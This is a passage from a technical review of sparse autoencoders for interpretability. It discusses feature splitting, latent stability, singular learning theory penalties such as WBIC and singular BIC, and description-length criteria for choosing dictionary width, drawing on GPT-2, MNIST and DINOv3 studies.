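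Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They then moved latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones, a method they call stitching. Adding a latent usually lowers the reconstruction error if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower dictionary is below 0.7. They call these novel latents. Adding a latent above that threshold usually raises the error, because the dictionary then represents the same information twice. These reconstruction latents work only as replacements for the similar latents in the narrower dictionary.

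Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had no similar latent. So some of the latents in a wider dictionary capture information that the narrower one missed. Splitting doesn't fully explain the rest, because some reconstruction latents resembled several latents from a narrower dictionary at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

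Leask and colleagues then asked whether the latents of a wide dictionary could be broken into parts. They trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

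The decomposition shows that a latent can be clear and specific without being a basic unit, so a count of latents isn't necessarily a count of basic units. It doesn't establish 2,304 as the true count, because the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they missed a large share of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

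### The case for a fixed list

Feature splitting and differences between training runs have led many researchers to doubt that a unique list of features exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends describing the latents as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features" and reporting how stable they are across seeds.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest argument for a unique list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activation vectors are exact sums of at most K feature directions and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They also need a richness condition, which requires every set of K features to occur with values too varied to fit in any finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

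Under these assumptions, they proved that no other dictionary meeting the same isometry condition, whatever its width, can describe the data exactly with fewer than K active latents, and that a narrower one needs at least 2K. The theorem allows both the width and the number of active latents to vary, so it rules out the trade-off between them that produced the tie between six and nine. It doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because they aren't rich. No input is both red and blue, and on/off features always combine in the same proportion.

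Language has many similar restrictions, so the richness condition is hard to meet. When one feature implies another, as "lion" implies "animal", the directions are not unique even in this theory, because one can subtract some of the general direction from the specific one and adjust the general feature's value to compensate. But each feature is still active on the same inputs as before, so the number of features doesn't change.

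The theory also explains why dictionaries of different widths can contain different features. A dictionary that is too narrow but has the right k should recover the most common features, and wider ones should keep these and add rarer ones. General features lost to splitting should return in wider dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which represent a whole text by a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which does not optimize for sparsity, mostly found no shared directions.

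They also saw general features disappear and return. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest widths. But the larger dictionaries also had a larger k, the number of active latents. When the smaller dictionaries used the same k, the dip disappeared, which suggests that too small a k had caused the splitting.

This is good evidence that changing the width does not always produce an unrelated set of latents, but weaker evidence for a complete list of features. The proof guarantees only a small part of the dictionary. If feature frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows as the square root of the width. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered a much larger share. A core of features could persist across widths even if there is no definite list of rarer ones. The tests also used vectors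 for whole texts, which may behave differently from the activation vectors of single tokens.

### No list, or a list that training misses

Some of the disagreement clearly comes from training. It shrinks with more data, and in simulations with known features, autoencoders miss directions that better methods find. Training with an L1 penalty also gives much more stable latents than TopK, though with a larger reconstruction error. If the features were purely arbitrary, changing the training method would be unlikely to produce so much agreement.

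Better training may not remove all of the instability. On GPT-2, some latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, and on Pythia-160M, the encoder with the lowest error was the least consistent across training runs. Where a network represents something on a curve or in a shared plane, several sets of directions can describe it equally well, and none may be uniquely correct. Most plausibly, there is a core of common features that training finds repeatedly and a remainder that is less determinate. We don't know how much of that remainder is hidden structure and how much is arbitrary.

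The size of the stable core also depends on the training recipe, so counting only the core does not give a single number of features. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2, about 13,300 latents are stable with an L1 penalty, 8,600 with TopK at k = 64, and 8,200 with TopK at k = 80. A stricter similarity threshold lowers all three numbers. If there is a fixed list of features, the number of latents that recur should level off as the dictionary grows, and it should level off at the same value for different recipes.

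## What replaces the BIC penalty when components are not identifiable?

A dictionary with one latent too many is a singular model, even if activation vectors follow x = Df + e. The surplus latent can stay inactive, or it can duplicate another latent, in which case the two can split the activation between them in any proportion. In both cases, no amount of data can determine all the parameters.

When components are not identifiable, the Laplace approximation behind BIC fails. The likelihood has a ridge instead of a peak, and doesn't narrow along the ridge as n grows. The Fisher information matrix J loses rank, so its determinant is zero and the term ln |J| is minus infinity.

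### A surplus component by hand

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, illustrate the problem with a mixture of two normal distributions. Both have variance 1, their means are μ₁ and μ₂, and their weights are α and 1 − α. Suppose the data come from a single normal distribution with mean 0. The mixture can reproduce it in three ways:

- Both means are 0, and α is anything.
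- α is 0, μ₂ is 0, and μ₁ is anything.
- α is 1, μ₁ is 0, and μ₂ is anything.

The evidence depends on how much of the prior gives distributions that n observations can't tell apart from the true one. Take a value of α well inside the range from 0 to 1. The mean of the mixture has to be within about 1/√n of zero, which ties μ₂ to μ₁ and leaves a fraction n^(−1/2) of the prior. Moving the two means apart while keeping the overall mean at zero raises the variance by an amount proportional to μ₁². The data determine the variance to within about 1/√n, so μ₁ can be as large as n^(−1/4). The weight α remains free. The fraction of the prior that fits is therefore about

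n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/4) = n^(−3/4)

The cases with a silent component add only about 1/n. Minus twice the logarithm of n^(−3/4) is 1.5 ln n, whereas BIC counts three parameters and gives a penalty of 3 ln n. The penalty for a single normal distribution with a free mean is ln n, so the surplus component should add 0.5 ln n, but BIC adds 2 ln n. For n = 1,000, these amounts are 3.5 and 13.8, so BIC understates the odds of the larger model by a factor of about 180.

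Drton and Plummer checked the penalty by simulation, averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. For samples of 50 to 100 observations, the penalty grew as 1.62 ln n, close to the theoretical 1.5 ln n. When the data came from two normal distributions with means −2 and 2, it grew as 2.98 ln n, almost exactly as BIC assumes. The right penalty for the same model therefore depends on the distribution that generated the data.

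### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe developed the general theory, called singular learning theory. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives its main result as

−ln evidence ≈ −ln p(y | θ₀) + λ ln n

Here θ₀ is a parameter value that brings the model as close as possible to the true distribution. The number λ is the learning coefficient, not the weight of the L1 penalty. On the scale of the misfit, the penalty is 2λ ln n, so 2λ replaces the number of parameters. In the mixture example, λ is 3/4 if the data come from one normal distribution and 3/2 if they come from two.

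The coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of adequate parameter values shrinks as data accumulate. To calculate it, one changes coordinates until the distance from the true distribution becomes a product of powers such as u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂), while the volume element of the prior contains factors u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂). Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) among the coordinates. In a regular model with q parameters, the distance grows as u², where u is the radius around the single best point, and the volume element contains u^(q−1). This gives λ = q/2, the value BIC uses. If the prior is smooth and positive everywhere, λ can be smaller than q/2 but never larger.

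Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, calculated λ exactly for a close relative of the dictionary model. Factor analysis also has the form x = Df + e, but the values in f are normally distributed instead of sparse. For p measured variables, k fitted factors and r true ones, they found

λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4

The formula holds for all but some exceptional covariance matrices. If k equals r, λ is half the number of free parameters, so BIC's penalty is correct for the true model. Adding one surplus factor raises BIC's penalty by (p − r) ln n and the correct penalty by half as much. With 50 variables, five true factors and n = 1,000, BIC's penalty rises by 311 and the correct penalty by 155.

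Ordinary BIC thus penalizes surplus latents too heavily when the model is correct. It does the same to real components that are so weak that the data hardly distinguish them from absent ones, so it tends to select too few components in moderate samples. It can still select the right number as the sample grows. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves this for factor analysis under explicit assumptions, even though BIC's penalty there doesn't match the marginal likelihood. A wrong noise model causes the opposite error, because it makes surplus latents look useful.

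### WBIC

The learning coefficient depends on the unknown true distribution, so we can't insert it directly into the formula. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids calculating it. WBIC is the average of −ln p(y | θ) over a flattened posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/ln n. For n = 1,000, β is 0.145, so the posterior is about as broad as if there were 145 observations.

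Flattening raises the average loss above its minimum by about λ/β, which equals λ ln n. In the free-mean example, the flattened posterior of the mean has variance 1/(nβ), so the average loss rises by n/2 times that variance, or ½ ln n. BIC's penalty of ln n is twice as large because its misfit term is minus twice the log-likelihood.

Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outputs from several inputs through a matrix of limited rank. There were six inputs, six outputs and 500 observations, and the true rank was 3. WBIC selected rank 3 in all 100 simulated data sets. Watanabe also estimated λ by comparing two values of β, and the estimates were close to the theoretical values.

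| Fitted rank | Half the free parameters | λ in theory | λ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 18 | 17 | 16.5 |

This was an easy selection problem. Ranks 1 and 2 fitted far worse than rank 3, and BIC would have penalised the higher ranks even more than WBIC did, so the test doesn't show that WBIC selects better than BIC.

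WBIC also takes a lot of computation for large models. The test took 250,000 sampling steps per model, and the largest model had 72 parameters. A decoder with a million latents in 4,096 dimensions has about four billion parameters. Researchers instead estimate a local version of λ around one trained solution, using approximate gradient-based sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes this as the only method that currently scales to large networks, but warns that the estimates may be systematically biased and that the method's theory has gaps.

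### Singular BIC

Drton and Plummer's criterion uses known values of λ and needs no sampling. The difficulty is circular, since the penalty for a model with i components depends on the true number j, which is what we want to find. They calculate an approximate evidence for each possible j:

L(i, j) = maximum likelihood of model i × n^(−λ(i, j))

They then average over all j up to i, weighting each by the probability that j is the true number. Those probabilities depend on the evidence, so they use the approximations themselves as weights:

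L(i) = Σ L(i, j) L(j) / Σ L(j)

For the smallest model, this is ordinary BIC. Each larger model then requires solving one quadratic equation, which has exactly one positive solution.

Suppose that a second normal component lowers the misfit by 8 in a sample of 1,000. BIC's penalty for the component is 13.8, which gives odds of 18 to 1 against it. The singular BIC's penalty is 3.5 if the component is surplus and 13.8 if it is real. Solving the quadratic equation gives an effective penalty of 6.0 and odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the component. If the component lowered the misfit by 40 instead, there would be little doubt that it was real, and the penalty would return to 13.8.

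The lighter penalty helped in Drton and Plummer's simulations. In a reduced-rank regression with 10 outputs, 15 inputs and a true rank of 5, the singular BIC selected the correct rank in the vast majority of 200 data sets with 300 observations each. BIC selected rank 3 or 4 in nearly all 200. With 1,000 observations, both criteria were almost always right.

They also analyzed real data, the exchange rates of six currencies over 143 observations. Full Bayesian sampling gave two factors a probability of 88% or 98%, depending on the prior, and three factors the rest. The singular BIC came closer to these results than BIC, which gave two factors too high a probability.

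### How light should the penalty be?

For many models, only upper bounds on λ are known, and these depend on the prior. Drton and Plummer studied such bounds in latent class analysis, which sorts people into hidden groups by their yes/no answers. With eight questions, a surplus class adds nine parameters, so the BIC penalty for it is 9 ln n. The upper bound on the penalty is φ ln n, where φ is a parameter of the prior on class sizes. A small φ makes nearly empty classes probable, and φ = 1 gives a uniform prior. The table shows how often each criterion found the true four classes in 100 data sets with classes of unequal size.

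| Observations | BIC | Singular BIC, φ = 4.5 | Singular BIC, φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 47 | 59 |
| 300 | 7 | 73 | 72 |
| 500 | 47 | 97 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 100 | 91 |

With φ = 3, the errors in larger samples came from selecting too many classes. With φ = 1, the criterion nearly always selected six classes, the largest number allowed. This is unsurprising, because nine unnecessary parameters in a regular model would lower the misfit by 9 on average, while ln 1,000 is 6.9. The criterion uses the maximum likelihood, which includes this improvement from fitting noise, but treats the improvement as negligible compared with ln n.

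This would be a much more serious problem for sparse dictionaries. A dictionary with one active latent per input resembles a mixture whose components have about d parameters each. If the same bound applied with φ = 1, the penalty for a surplus latent would be about ln n, which is 21 for a billion inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, fitting the latent's direction alone to noise could lower the misfit by thousands. A penalty can therefore have the right coefficient on ln n and still be useless for counting latents at any realistic sample size.

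Watanabe points out that a lower penalty improves prediction but makes it harder to identify the true model. To identify the true model, he recommends Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at the singularities and makes λ at least half the parameter count. The penalty for a surplus component is then at least as large as under BIC. BIC's penalty is therefore too large relative to the one a smooth prior gives, but someone who wants to count components may have good reason to keep it.

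### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) is the closest application to features in superposition. The network in this study compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Exactly one feature is active on each input, with a value between 0 and 1. The network can place all six feature directions at the corners of a hexagon, or place five at the corners of a pentagon and ignore the sixth.

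| Arrangement | Loss per input | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Both arrangements belong to the same 18-parameter network, so BIC would penalize them equally and always select the hexagon. Their learning coefficients differ because the pentagon leaves three parameters free. The two coordinates of the ignored feature's direction can vary without affecting the loss, and its bias can take any sufficiently negative value. Each free parameter lowers λ by ½. A silent latent in an oversized dictionary has the same freedom.

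The hexagon's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while its extra penalty is 1.5 ln n plus 2.75 from the prior. The two are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each sample size and saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700. Without the term from the prior, the predicted switch would be at about 445, so even here the terms that BIC drops have a noticeable effect.

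This is good evidence that the learning coefficient correctly describes Bayesian selection in a small network with superposition. It doesn't show that the posterior reveals the number of features, since the data contain six at every sample size, but solutions that represent only five have higher posterior probability until n reaches about 600. The switching point also depends on the assumed noise variance. Halving that variance has the same effect as doubling n, so it would move the switch to about 300 inputs without changing the features in the data.

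Ordinary training may not follow the evidence either. In the same study, gradient descent often moved from simpler arrangements to more complex ones, but the researchers never saw it switch from the pentagon to the hexagon.

### No coefficient for sparse dictionaries yet

Nobody appears to have published a learning coefficient for a sparse autoencoder or a sparse dictionary. The nearest result is for non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a data matrix by the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026) proved in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* that each surplus component adds at most half the data matrix's smaller dimension to the learning coefficient λ. For a 100 by 1,000 matrix, a surplus component has 1,100 entries but adds at most 100 ln n to the penalty.

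We can't use this bound for a sparse autoencoder because it assumes that the true number of components is no larger than either dimension of the matrix, which excludes superposition. The sample size n is also the number of repeated observations of the whole matrix, so the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows, whereas each new activation vector in a dictionary adds its own latent values. Sparsity would also change the geometry, because it rules out many of the alternative factorisations that make λ small.

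### A wrong likelihood

Even an exact learning coefficient would not correct a wrong noise model or dependence between tokens. Drton and Plummer's consistency proof assumes that one of the candidate models is true. Watanabe presents WBIC as valid even when none is, but his proof requires that the log-density ratio between the best distribution in the model and any nearby one not fluctuate too much compared with its average. He notes that this condition generally fails when the model is both wrong and singular, as a sparse dictionary for real activations probably is.

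Where WBIC works, it approximates the evidence, and under a wrong model the evidence itself can favour ever larger numbers of components. A lighter penalty would speed up this growth. In the earlier calculation with g = 0.1 and a billion activation vectors, BIC selected 4.8 million latents, and halving its penalty would raise this to 9.7 million. With enough data, the singular criteria should also end up with the same penalty as BIC. When every extra latent reduces the error slightly, none is strictly surplus, so λ returns to half the number of free parameters, as it did for the ranks below 3 in Watanabe's test. The selected width then keeps growing with n.

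## What happens when description length is used to choose a sparse autoencoder?

Nobody appears to have used AIC or BIC to set the width of a language-model autoencoder. Three searches in December 2026, one of preprints and two of the web, found no example, although such a short check could have missed one. The closest method researchers have tried is description length. Its two-part form agrees with BIC for large n, but the researcher chooses how to encode each part of the message, and that choice can change which dictionary gives the shortest description.

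### Image dictionaries

Ramírez and Sapiro used description length to size dictionaries for greyscale photographs, where each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. They cut the images into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and encoded every patch without loss. The message has three parts:

1. The active atoms of each patch. It takes log₂ N bits to send how many there are and log₂ C(N, k) bits to send which ones. Each active atom then needs one bit for its sign and a few more for its size, rounded to steps of 16.
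2. The residual, rounded to whole pixel values.
3. The dictionary, at roughly ½ log₂ n bits per entry.

The encoder adds atoms to a patch only while the message gets shorter, so nobody has to choose k in advance.

Their model of the residual is more realistic than the usual one. It treats the residual as the sum of Gaussian measurement noise, with a variance estimated from the image, and a heavier-tailed random term for what the dictionary systematically fails to capture. The only true noise in activation vectors is rounding error, so nearly all of their residual would belong to the second term.

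To choose the dictionary size, they either start with too many atoms and remove the least used ones, or start with none and add them one at a time. Both searches stop when the message no longer gets shorter. On a large photograph collection, the first method reduced 256 atoms to 250 and used 4.1 bits per pixel, compared with 8 for the raw images. In *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2010) had also arrived at 250 atoms, with a code that used about twice as many bits for each dictionary entry. For a large collection, the dictionary is such a small part of the message that doubling its length hardly matters.

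The 2010 paper reports that the final number of atoms reflects the intuitive complexity of the data. The evidence is thin, since two individual textures needed 210 and 201 atoms, nearly as many as the whole photograph collection. For Barbara, a standard test photograph, pruning reduced 512 atoms to 200.

On another test image, Boats, the selected size depended mostly on how the search was done:

| Search | Atoms selected | Bits per pixel | Time |
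|---|---|---|---|
| Remove atoms from the 250-atom dictionary | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Add atoms, retraining fully each time | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Add atoms, retraining briefly each time | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, but its message is less than 2% shorter. This difference is minor for compression but large if description length is used as a statistical criterion. In an image of 512 × 512 pixels, 0.09 bits per pixel add up to about 24,000 bits, which as log odds would be overwhelming evidence for 170 atoms over 20. The search that stopped at 34 atoms did so because adding one more made the message longer, even though a much larger dictionary would have made it shorter.

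### Choosing an autoencoder within a tolerance

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought the idea to sparse autoencoders. Their code is lossy. Instead of sending the residual, they fix how much error they will tolerate and look for the shortest message within that limit. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set a maximum error. This can be a reconstruction error or the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations.
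2. Train autoencoders with different widths and values of L0 that stay within the maximum.
3. Round the latent values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. For each latent, count how often each rounded value occurs, including zero, and compute the entropy −Σ p log₂ p. This is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for that latent. Add up the entropies of all latents.
5. Select the autoencoder with the lowest total.

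They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The autoencoders worked on the images themselves rather than on a network's activations. All had the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150, and about 5 bits per non-zero value were enough that rounding did not noticeably change it.

Narrow autoencoders needed many active latents per image, and most of the message's bits encoded their values. These latents showed small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns like those from principal component analysis. Very wide autoencoders needed few active latents but many bits to identify them, and their latents looked like whole digits copied from the data. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest message, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

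This result is encouraging, because sparsity alone would have favoured the memorised digits. But it is the only trained example in the paper, and the judgement that strokes are the right parts is based on looking at them. Handwritten digits have no known number of strokes to compare with the selected width. Ayonrinde and colleagues connect the minimum to the "bounce" that Bricken and colleagues saw on synthetic data, but the true number of features in that data was known.

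They also noticed that the number of dead latents began to increase at about the width where the description length did, but they did not test this systematically. If the pattern holds, counting dead latents would be an easy way to check the selected width, although the result would depend on the training recipe.

The total in step 4 leaves out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the sender transmits the decoder only once, so its share of the message is negligible for a large data set. This is usually right for language models. A decoder with 25,000 latents in 768 dimensions has 19.2 million entries, which at ½ log₂ n bits each add 0.29 bits per token to a message describing a billion tokens. The omission matters more for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, each covering 784 pixels, would add about 100 bits per image, enough to shift the minimum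 towards narrower dictionaries.

So this criterion is nearly the reverse of BIC with a decoder-only penalty, because it counts the bits needed to encode the choice of latents but not those needed to encode the decoder. Every part of the total grows in proportion to n, so the selected width doesn't keep rising with more data.

### How many bits does a GPT-2 activation need?

For a language model, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three cases with a simple upper bound instead of trained autoencoders. If a token activates k of N latents and each value takes B bits, the message for that token needs at most about

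k(B + log₂ N)

bits. A public autoencoder for GPT-2 small has N = 25,000 and k = 65. With B = 7, each active latent takes 7 + 14.6 bits, and the whole token takes 1,405. Sending the 768 coordinates of the activation vector directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

The third case is the sparsest possible dictionary, with a separate latent for every possible activation vector. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the autoencoder was trained on sequences of 128, so N is 50,257 to the power 128. This makes log₂ N 1,999, and with k = 1 the formula gives 2,006 bits. The paper prints 13,993, which comes from multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. With the correction, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest message, but the extreme dictionary needs less than half as many bits as the dense code instead of more.

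These numbers also overstate the ordinary autoencoder's advantage. It explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are treated as exact, a comparison that Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge is slightly unfair. If a code is allowed to lose a share ε of the variance, a Gaussian coordinate needs only ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 0.07 this is 1.92 bits, or 1,473 for all 768 coordinates. Activation vectors should need fewer, because their variance is spread unevenly over directions and a code can use more bits for the directions with more variance.

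The autoencoder's 1,405 bits are also an overestimate, because the formula includes the bits needed to send the 65 active latents in a particular order, which the receiver doesn't need. Sending them as an unordered set takes log₂ C(25,000, 65) = 648 bits instead of 950, for a total of 1,103. Giving common latents shorter codewords would save more. At equal error, then, the dense code needs at most a third more bits than the sparse one, rather than nearly four times as many, and it might need fewer, so these figures don't settle whether the autoencoder compresses GPT-2's activations better than a good dense code would.

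Suppose the extreme dictionary had one latent for each activation vector in an actual sample of a billion tokens, and no others. Naming one of a billion latents takes 30 bits, so the formula gives a total of 37 bits, far less than for the ordinary autoencoder. But this dictionary just stores the data. It is a bad description because its decoder needs 5,376 bits for each direction and uses that direction for only one token. Dropping the decoder from the total is therefore safe only when each latent is used for many inputs. Measuring the error on new data, which Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for small data sets, also rules out such a dictionary, because stored vectors reconstruct new ones badly.

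### When does a wider dictionary pay?

Doubling the width adds one bit to the name of every active latent. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the cost per active latent rises from 21.6 to 22.6 bits. The message gets shorter only if the number of active latents falls below

65 × 21.6/22.6 = 62.1

while the error stays the same. Doubling the dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 latents therefore pays if it saves about three active latents per token. With the more efficient code for unordered sets, it has to save about four, because removing a latent saves fewer bits under that code.

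Doubling the number of latents shortens the message only if it reduces L0 by more than a fraction 1/(B + log₂ N + 1). This threshold is 4.4% at 25,000 latents and falls slowly to 3.6% at a million. If every doubling reduced L0 by 5%, each would shorten the message, and the criterion would select the widest autoencoder available. If every doubling reduced it by 3%, none would shorten the message until the dictionary had about 40 million latents, and the criterion would select the narrowest. A minimum between the two appears only if the reductions start above the threshold and then drop below it, as they evidently did for MNIST. Ayonrinde and colleagues didn't measure this curve for a language model.

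The threshold also depends on how precisely the values are sent. Suppose that doubling the width to 50,000 latents reduces L0 by 4%. At 7 bits per value, the message grows from 1,405 to 1,411 bits, so description length favors the narrower dictionary. At 16 bits per value, it shrinks from 1,990 to 1,972 bits, which favors the wider one, because each active latent removed now saves more bits. This is why the third step of the procedure ties the precision to the tolerance instead of leaving it to the user. Using the same precision for all latents is still a choice. For some latents, it may only matter whether they are on or off, while the network may use small differences in the values of others.

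### When does splitting a latent shorten the message?

Sparsity always favors giving a common combination of features its own latent, but description length favors it only in some cases, and Ayonrinde and colleagues derive a rule for when. Suppose two features, A and B, are each either on or off. One dictionary could have a latent for each feature and use both when the features occur together. Another could have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, with at most one active at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct every input equally well.

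An on/off latent that is on with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per input. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the two-latent dictionary takes 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input. The three-latent dictionary takes 2H(0.1 − q) + H(q) bits, where q is the share of inputs that contain both features.

| Inputs with both features | Two latents: L0 | Three latents: L0 | Two latents: bits | Three latents: bits |
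|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When 1% of inputs contain both features, the rate expected by chance, keeping the features separate gives the shorter message. At 8%, they nearly always occur together, and splitting gives a clearly shorter message. The two dictionaries give messages of equal length at about 2.5%, when a quarter of the inputs with A also contain B.

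The rule comes from coding each latent separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four states (neither feature, A alone, B alone and both), so coding the latents jointly takes the same number of bits for either dictionary, 0.680 when 8% of inputs contain both features. The two-latent dictionary needs 0.938 bits only because separate coding ignores how often B accompanies A. With a joint code, the two-latent dictionary would have the shorter total description however often the features occur together, because its decoder takes fewer bits to describe.

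Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately so that people can understand each latent without knowing which others are active. The explanation of an activation vector is then the sum of the explanations of its latents. They call this property independent additivity. This requirement is sensible for interpretation, but it concerns what a human can follow, and the network may well treat A and B as two features even when they usually occur together.

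Coding each latent separately can favour splitting even when the underlying features are independent, as in the coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues. If all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common, colour and shape are independent. Six latents for the colours and shapes then take 6H(1/3) = 5.5 bits, while nine latents for the combinations take 9H(1/9) = 4.5. The six latents take more bits because the separate code allows for shapes with two colours, which never occur. A joint code would need log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits for either dictionary.

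*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of neural networks, claims that description length solves three problems of sparse autoencoders: undesired splitting, the choice of width, and the lack of a unique explanation. The coloured shapes show that this claim is too strong for splitting, and also for uniqueness, because the preferred dictionary changes with the code. The paper leaves open whether the selected latents correspond to anything that affects the network's behaviour.

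### Features that imply other features

When one feature implies another, coding each latent separately favours absorption. Suppose that 10% of inputs mention an animal and 4% mention a bird. If an "animal" latent and a "bird" latent are both active for birds, the message takes H(0.1) + H(0.04) = 0.711 bits. If only the "bird" latent is active for birds, and the other latent is active only for the remaining animals, the message takes H(0.06) + H(0.04) = 0.570 bits. The criterion would therefore remove the general animal latent, even if the network uses a general animal feature.

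Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a different architecture for such cases, in which latents form trees and a child can be active only when its parent is. The description includes whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.4) = 0.566 bits and keeps a latent that is active for all animals.

They show that the tree always has a shorter description length than the pair of mutually exclusive latents. In this example the saving is less than 1%, so description length alone would be a weak reason to prefer the tree. Changing another coding assumption, such as the precision of the values, could easily outweigh a difference that small. The stronger reason is that the tree keeps the general feature, which matters to someone looking for a latent that detects every animal.

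### Blocks of latents

Description length can be used to compare different kinds of dictionary as well as different sizes. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines whether the unit of a dictionary should be a single direction or a block of several. Each block is either off or on, and an active block can use all of its b directions freely. One block can therefore represent a curve or surface that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would need many latents to cover. An ordinary sparse autoencoder that allows negative values is the special case b = 1.

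They trained three versions of the block dictionary on 768-dimensional activation vectors from the image model DINOv3. They varied the block size from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks per input from 8 to 64, training 288 dictionaries in total. Reconstruction improved whenever any of these three numbers increased, so reconstruction error could not be used to choose between the dictionaries.

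Fel and colleagues based the tolerance on what the activations are used for. They rounded the activation vectors more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers still performed on them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounded vectors explained less than 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed vectors that explained about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore used tolerated errors of 20% and 10%, and also tried 5% and 1%.

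The message has four parts: which blocks are active, the values inside them, the residual, and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks saves the most bits on the first part. With 16,384 blocks of three directions each and 32 active blocks, identifying the active ones takes log₂ C(16,384, 32) = 330 bits. With an unstructured dictionary that has the same directions and the same number of active values, identifying the 96 active latents out of 49,152 takes 998 bits. Larger blocks also shrink the residual, but the message must then include more values for each active block.

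When the directions within a block were forced to be perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest messages. Without this constraint, the best block size was between one and three. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid coarse, and trust only the general trend. Small blocks did better than single directions at every tolerance they tried, so the comparison of architectures is more robust than the choice of dictionary size for Boats, where even changing the search method changed the chosen size eightfold.

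The grid gave blocks some advantage. A dictionary of single directions had at most 32,768 directions and 64 active values, while one with blocks of four could have up to 131,072 directions and 256 active values. Wider and less sparse ordinary autoencoders might have closed part of the gap, but description length can only be used to compare trained candidates.

Two other experiments support using blocks. On artificial data made by adding up known curves and surfaces, the block dictionaries recovered 93–97% of the variance of each curve or surface, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. On real activations, blocks with up to 16 directions used only about three on average, as measured by how evenly a block's variance was spread across its directions.

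The number of features counted can depend more on the unit chosen than on the dictionary's width. In the image model InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found many separate neurons and latents for curves, each responding to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary in which a single block responds to curves of every orientation, and the values within the block show which orientation is present. Counting blocks would therefore give one feature where counting latents would give many. But the study uses description length to compare block sizes at each dictionary width, and doesn't present the number of blocks as an estimate of how many features DINOv3 has.

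### What the code charges for

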